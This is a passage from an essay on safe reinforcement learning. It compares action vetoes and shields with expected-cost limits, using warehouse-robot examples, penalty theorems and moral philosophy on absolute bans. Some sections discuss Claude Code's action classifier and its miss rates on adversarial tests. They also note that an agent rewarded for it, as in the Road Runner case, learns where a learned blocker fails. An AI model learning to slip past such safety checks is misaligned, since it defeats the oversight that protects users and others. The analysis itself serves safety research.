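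Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares a later version with people. During a programming task, 1,053 paid testers were asked to approve a plainly dangerous command. They refused 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they had no real project at stake, but the system is also meant for users who approve every request without checking. After improvements, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses fell from 12% to 7%. Miss rates depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand figure of 81% for a stress test, a rate that was high partly because some of the actions never reached the classifier. Anthropic says the system "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review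 high-stakes changes.

### What happens during training

The action check runs only when the model is in use, and InferenceGuard starts from a finished model, so neither prevents harm during reinforcement learning. Safe RLHF, RePO and the GPT-5 method act during training, but they score harmful answers after the model has written them.

Harmful actions during training matter much less for a model that only writes text than for a robot, because the model's harmful answers go to a reward model and a cost model rather than to someone who might act on them. The people most exposed are the crowdworkers who label these answers. Dai and colleagues mention regular meetings to relieve the workers' stress. An expected-cost method can therefore learn from thousands of failures that hurt hardly anyone, which removes one of the main arguments for vetoing actions from the first episode onward.

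If a language model agent trains with real tools, and its commands can reach a live database or other people's computers, a deletion during training is as permanent as one after deployment. Developers then need either a training environment isolated from those systems or an action veto that works from the start of training.

In Road Runner, the agent eventually found a position where the learned blocker failed, because doing so was rewarded. An agent trained under a classifier can likewise learn which harmful actions get through. If the check is used only after training, the agent doesn't learn its gaps during training, but it also gets less practice working within the check's limits. Claude Code partly makes up for this by telling the agent why it blocked an action, so that the agent can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

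### Why a shield's guarantee does not carry over

Engineers compute a shield by working backwards from a known set of failures through a model small enough to search. For text, the transitions are known, since each new token is added to the end, but there are too many states. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are a billion possible texts of two tokens, which is about as many states as the best methods for computing shields can handle. A text of 100 tokens has around $10^{450}$ possibilities. The drone's engineers could ignore everything except position and wind, but nobody knows of a similarly short list of features that determines whether a text is harmful.

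For a software agent, even the transitions are unknown, because the effect of a command depends on the files, the network and what other people are doing. Whether that effect counts as a failure can also depend on what the user meant. Deleting a set of old files, for example, is a failure if the user was talking about different files. Complete knowledge of the computer would not settle this, so membership in the set of failure states $F$ is a matter of judgement, and a learned model is used to classify the states.

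Anthropic has since added categories of action that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. These resemble a shield's absolute rules more closely, but they depend on the classifier correctly identifying which actions belong to them. Unlike a shield, the classifier also doesn't establish that the agent can still avoid failure after an action it approves.

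A shield needs a safe action to fall back on, and this is easier to provide for a language model than for a warehouse robot. A robot that is moving too fast may have no safe action left, but a language model can usually decline to answer, and an agent can usually ask before running a command. The fallback is used only if the classifier notices the danger. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, about 170 of every 1,000 that the agent attempts will go ahead. The veto makes such harm roughly six times rarer, and the amount that remains depends on how often the agent attempts dangerous actions.

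## Which failures call for a veto, and which for a cost limit?

A veto is more demanding for engineers than a cost limit because they have to know the hazards before training starts. People who favour vetoes for catastrophes give three arguments, each only partly right: the loss is irreversible, no reward should offset it, and it happens too rarely to measure.

### When nothing comes after the failure

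Limiting an average makes sense when there are many episodes. Forty scrapes in one shift and none in the next nineteen cost the company as much in repairs as two scrapes in each of those twenty shifts. But if a failure closes the warehouse, there are no later shifts to bring the average down.

Suppose a warehouse robot can raise a day's profit from 100 to 110 by taking a shortcut past some drums of solvent, but on one day in 1,000 the shortcut starts a fire that destroys the warehouse. If each day is a training episode, the next episode begins with the warehouse intact, so the shortcut earns 10 more per episode and the robot learns to take it. The real warehouse stays destroyed after a fire. Over 1,000 days, a robot that always takes the shortcut works for 632 days on average and earns about 70,000, while one that never takes it earns 100,000.

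This objection applies more to averaging over short episodes than to expected values in general. If one episode covered all 1,000 days, expected reward would include the lost profit, and the best policy would avoid the shortcut for most of that time. It would still take the shortcut in roughly the last three months, when too little future profit would remain to outweigh the gain.

An injury to a worker is different because the fleet keeps working afterwards, so injuries per million shifts is a meaningful statistic. But later safe shifts don't undo the harm to the person who was hurt, which is a reason to set the limit at or near zero. Whether a veto or a penalty is the better way to meet that limit is a separate question.

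### Can enough reward buy a failure?

If the penalty for an injury is 1,000 units, a policy that gains 1,001 units of reward by causing one has a net gain. But the reward in a real task is limited, and if no policy can gain more than 500 units, causing an injury always results in a net loss.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a theorem of this kind for deterministic environments. They subtract a penalty $p$ when the agent enters a failure state, and assume that an agent that has left the safe set fails within $T$ steps whatever it does. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and, in the worst case, a safe state offers no future reward at all. Every optimal policy that starts in the safe set then avoids failure if $p$ is larger than

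$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the most reward the agent can collect between leaving the safe set and failing. The second accounts for the reward from the step that takes it out of the set. Dividing by $\gamma^T$ offsets the discounting of the penalty. These policies also earn as much as the best safe policy, even with a larger penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) proves a similar result for an agent that receives a fixed negative reward at every step after a failure.

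The penalty can be small. A warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second that can no longer stop in time to avoid a worker hits them within two seconds, or 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 25 is enough. But the required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure. If a battery catches fire 500 steps after it is damaged, the penalty has to be about 15,000. For a more short-sighted agent, with a discount factor of 0.9, even a delay of 100 steps requires a penalty of about 420,000.

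In principle, then, a large enough finite cost does the work of a ban.

Engineers often can't calculate the threshold, as Massiani and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on how long every doomed state takes to fail, and an engineer who knows those times already has much of the information needed to build a shield. Choosing an enormous penalty to make sure it exceeds the threshold can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems. When the failure happens only by chance, the threshold rises as the probability falls, reaching a million in the earlier example of a one-in-a-million injury.

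The threshold also depends on the rewards. If the company doubles the reward for each box, a penalty that was just large enough becomes too small, whereas the safe set that a veto uses stays the same. And the theorem describes optimal policies, which training may never reach. In Pong, the penalised agent kept causing catastrophes even though the penalty for each one was larger than the best return it ever achieved.

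Fixed penalties can still work well where failures are common enough to learn from. Massiani and colleagues cite a Safety Gym benchmark in which penalty methods found policies that met the constraints and did better than CPO.

### Too rare to measure

If injuries are rare enough, a log of shifts will usually contain none, and neither will the batches that CPO learns from. The estimated cost is then zero, so increasing the penalty on it has no effect.

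One remedy is to count a warning sign that occurs more often than the failure itself. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) bases the cost in a set of driving simulations on how close the car comes to other vehicles, because collisions are much rarer than near-collisions. If the warehouse robot passes too close to a worker once in 100 shifts, engineers can estimate that rate from a few thousand shifts. But they can't easily check how well near misses predict injuries without observing some injuries. A worker who steps backwards from behind a shelf may be hit without any near misses beforehand.

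A simulator can also make rare events common, for example by starting many episodes with a worker in the robot's path. This helps only with the kinds of accidents engineers thought to simulate.

Rare failures are a problem for learned vetoes too. The Pong blocker, for example, needed 120 examples of catastrophes. The argument from rarity therefore favours methods that use outside knowledge, such as a shield whose model includes the physics of braking, over methods that have to learn from failures. It is the hardest of the three arguments to answer, because it holds however bad anyone judges an injury to be.

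### Where a veto forbids too much

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues introduce ProSh with a small example in which strict vetoes do badly. An agent chooses between action $a_0$, which in effect leads to a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and action $a_1$, which leads to neither. Its budget for expected cost is 0.5. If the agent takes $a_0$ with probability $\theta$, its expected reward and expected cost are both $\theta$, so the best policy within the budget takes each action half the time and earns an expected reward of 0.5.

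A classic shield would block $a_0$, leaving the agent with nothing. Sauté RL, which tracks cumulative cost within each episode, can't find the best policy either, because using $a_0$ once exceeds the budget.

The example depends on the cost coming in one lump that is larger than the budget. In the two-aisle warehouse, where the budget is two scrapes per shift, a strict limit on every shift does much better:

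| Rule | Average reward per shift | Scrapes per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Never risk a scrape | 80 | None |
| Use the narrow aisle until the second scrape, then the wide one | 89.99 | Never more than two |
| Use the narrow aisle on a quarter of trips, at random | 90 | Two on average, but more than two in about 32% of shifts |

The cap on each shift lowers reward by only 0.01 and prevents every bad shift. It works because the robot can count its scrapes, each trip causes at most one, and the wide aisle is always available. If the budget were half a scrape per shift, the cap would rule out the narrow aisle and the robot would earn 80. An expected-cost limit would let it use the narrow aisle on one trip in 16 and earn 82.5.

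The case for averaging is therefore strongest when the company can tolerate a harm, but less than once per episode on average. In this example, banning scrapes outright loses 10 per shift, far more than capping them does. The loss could be larger in a real warehouse, since a shield would have to close every route where a slipping wheel might touch a shelf. The strictest shield in the windy grid similarly forced the drone to take a longer route.

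### If any chance of disaster is forbidden

Moral philosophers have a similar problem with absolute prohibitions. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, how sure must a rescuer be that the skier is guilty before shooting?

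Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three possible rules for an absolute ban:

- The ban applies whenever there is any chance of a violation. Almost every action carries some chance of almost any outcome, so hardly anything remains permissible. A robot that moves could injure somebody, and so could one that stands still if somebody trips over it.
- The ban applies only when a violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the ban hardly ever applies.
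- The ban applies above some threshold of probability. Two actions can then each be permissible while doing both is not, because their risks add up.

Many vetoes use a threshold like this, and the agent in the four-step thought experiment went over its limit in just this way.

Huemer argues that applying the threshold to the whole sequence of actions instead would prohibit almost any criminal justice system in a large society. Even if a court convicts only when the probability that the defendant is innocent is below a thousandth of the threshold, it will almost certainly punish an innocent person over millions of trials. It is also unclear whose actions belong to the sequence. If every jury's verdicts count, the standard of proof has to rise with each trial. If only a juror's own verdicts count, two members of the same jury may need different standards.

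Aboodi and colleagues (2008) defend thresholds in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* by basing the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. For the warehouse, this could mean limiting the risk to each worker, without adding up the risks to different workers.

Huemer objects to a rule of this kind with an example from war, in which no innocent person may face more than a 10% risk of death. The rule would forbid a soldier to shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. But it would allow the soldier to have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million people, because each inhabitant's risk is 10%. A limit of one in 1,000 per worker would likewise allow a policy that is certain to injure one of 1,000 workers, as long as the victim is random. The company would also need a limit on the total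 number of injuries.

Thresholds have another weakness if the agent ignores the risks below them. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that the agent's choices then depend on how someone describes the possibilities. Suppose the agent ignores risks below one in 1,000, and in each of 20 aisles the risk of hitting a worker is one in 10,000. The agent ignores all 20 risks if they are listed separately, but not the combined risk of one in 500. It is also indifferent between two risks below the threshold, even if one is 1,000 times larger.

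Huemer would give up absolute bans. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight $W$, one with probability $p$ has weight $pW$. An expected-cost method treats harm the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a compromise that caps the value of good consequences and makes a violation bad enough to outweigh even the maximum. No benefit can then justify a sure violation, but a large enough benefit can justify a small risk of one. This resembles the finite penalty of Massiani and colleagues, which also relies on bounded rewards. The compromise has drawbacks, including extreme risk-aversion near the upper limit of value and risk-seeking near the lower one.

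These arguments make it hard to believe that an injury has infinite weight. But they don't show that a company should train its robot on $pW$, because $p is unknown$ and the robot can't learn a small $p$ without injuring people. A company that puts a finite weight on injuries can still choose a veto because it keeps $p$ low more reliably.

### A declared operating domain

Engineers avoid some of these problems by attaching conditions to the ban. Oh and colleagues refer to the operational design domain, a statement of the conditions under which a system should never have a given kind of failure. For the warehouse robot, these might be dry floors, loads of up to 30 kilograms and people who walk no faster than 2 metres per second. The veto guards against every outcome these conditions allow, however unlikely, but not outside the domain. Because the ban no longer covers everything that could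 conceivably happen, the robot can move. Oh and colleagues use bounds on what can happen for safety, and use probabilities only for performance, where the agent maximises its average reward.

Someone still has to decide which conditions are rare enough to leave out of the robot's domain. If a worker runs through the warehouse in one shift out of 10,000, a fleet will leave its domain about 100 times in a million shifts. Most of these events won't injure anyone, and they happen often enough to count, so the company can put an ordinary limit on how often they happen and make the robot slow down when it detects one.

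A finite horizon can also help in two ways. The rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues looks only a short way ahead, but its guarantee holds beyond that horizon because a car that has stopped can stay where it is. For risks that no action can remove, such as sudden brake failure, the company can set a total risk limit for the life of the fleet and divide it among the shifts. With 100 robots working three shifts a day for ten years, a 1% chance of any injury over the whole period allows about one in 110 million per shift. Huemer criticises this rule for sequences, but his objection is weaker here because one company runs all the shifts and knows roughly how many there will be. The objection is strong again when a regulator has to add up the risks from every company.

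The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it unworkable to hold institutions of that size to a ban on all risk or to a fixed limit on the chance of ever harming an innocent person. It cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits that person. By this standard, the company would have to show what its workers gain from the robots, and a low injury rate alone would not be enough.

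### Using both

The simplest combination is a veto for a short list of catastrophes and a budget for everything else. An environment with a perfect filter is still an MDP, so engineers can add a cost for scrapes and train the robot with any expected-cost method. The reasoning behind the optimality theorem still applies, so the best policy within the scrape budget in the filtered environment is also the best of all policies that meet both requirements. Because the cost no longer includes injuries, the Lagrange multiplier only has to reflect the value of a scrape, which was 5 in the warehouse.

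The two limits can conflict. Suppose the veto closes the wide aisle at lunchtime because people are walking there, and the robot has 12 trips to make. Taking the narrow aisle each time would cause 2.4 scrapes on average, over the budget of two. The robot has to skip at least two trips and use the wide aisle for the rest of the shift. Engineers should therefore set the budget with the veto in place.

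Another combination uses a Lagrangian penalty to teach the agent a safety rule and a filter to enforce the same rule. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, do this for a simulated robot arm with two joints. A classical controller moves the arm, and a learned policy adds corrections. A neural network learns a Lyapunov function $V$, a measure of how far the system is from its target state, and the rule is that $V$ must shrink at a set rate. During training, a Lagrange multiplier penalises the average violation of this rule. The filter makes the smallest change to the torque that satisfies the rule. (In the published algorithm, it also acts during training.)

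For a single joint, the rule is $b\tau \le c$, where $\tau$ is the torque. If $b = 2$, $c = 6$ and the policy proposes a torque of 5, the filter reduces it to 3. When $b$ is close to zero, the torque has hardly any effect on $V$, so the filter has to make a large change to correct a small violation. With $b = 0.01$, correcting a violation of 0.1 means changing the torque by 10.

The results were good only near the centre of the training conditions. With a load of 0.4 kilograms, the average tracking error was 0.247 radians, compared with 0.417 for the classical controller alone and 0.397 for the learned corrections without the filter. In a separate test with no load, the error was 22.1 radians, compared with 0.5 for the classical controller. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute this partly to the problem with small $b$, which means the safety filter helped destabilise the arm. From 0.6 kilograms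 upwards, the error under normal friction was 7% to 28% higher than with the classical controller. Adding a safety margin for model inaccuracy also made tracking at 0.4 kilograms worse than with the classical controller. These figures measure tracking accuracy, not whether the combination prevents more accidents than a penalty or a filter alone.

Tomashevskiy turns a cost budget into a veto. The Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS) keeps a running account of cost and allows an action only if its estimated cost is at most

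$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t + \epsilon}\; g_t,$$

where $B$ is the budget, $C_t$ is the cost so far, $T$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The factor $g_t$ is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the proposed action fails the test, the shield picks the one with the lowest predicted risk. Each step can use up no more than its share of the remaining budget, so the total stays within $B$ if the cost estimates are right and an action that passes the test is always available.

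Giving each step an equal share of the remaining budget is stricter than the budget requires. With two scrapes allowed over 40 trips, the first trip's share is 0.05. A narrow trip has an expected cost of 0.2, so the shield blocks it until only ten trips are left. If the robot then scrapes a shelf, the shield blocks the narrow aisle again until only five trips are left. Ignoring $\epsilon$ and $g_t$, the robot earns about 87 per shift, compared with almost 90 if it just stops using the narrow aisle after the second scrape.

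In four driving simulations with varying traffic, CPSS reduced the average collision rate of a trained agent from 0.0822 to 0.0069, with a reduction of between 84% and 96% in each simulation. CPSS was compared only with the same agent without a shield, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is better than a fixed shield or a Lagrangian method. Some of the reported figures look like copying errors. In the merging task, for example, two of the unshielded agent's collision rates are 0.1231 and 0.1992, and its minimum distances in the same conditions are 12.31 and 19.92. Even if the results are accurate, a collision rate of 0.0069 is far too high where a collision could kill someone.

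### Sorting the robot's failures

| Failure | Suitable constraint | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping a shelf | Expected-cost limit, or a cap on each shift | A sensor that counts scrapes |
| Knocking over stock, where the damage varies widely | CVaR limit | Records of how much damage each accident caused |
| Driving into a worker | Veto within a declared domain | Braking distance, what the sensors can miss, how fast people move, and a safe way to stop |
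| Sudden brake failure | Limit on the probability over the fleet's life | Failure rates, with a margin for error |
| Harm that people recognise but can't model | Learned blocker, with a person to ask in doubtful cases | Labelled examples, including harmful ones |

The same event can belong in different rows. A scrape needs a veto if the shelf holds solvent drums, so the shield needs a list of those shelves. If nobody keeps the list up to date, the shield has to treat every shelf as dangerous, and the robot can't use the narrow aisle and loses 10 units of reward per shift.
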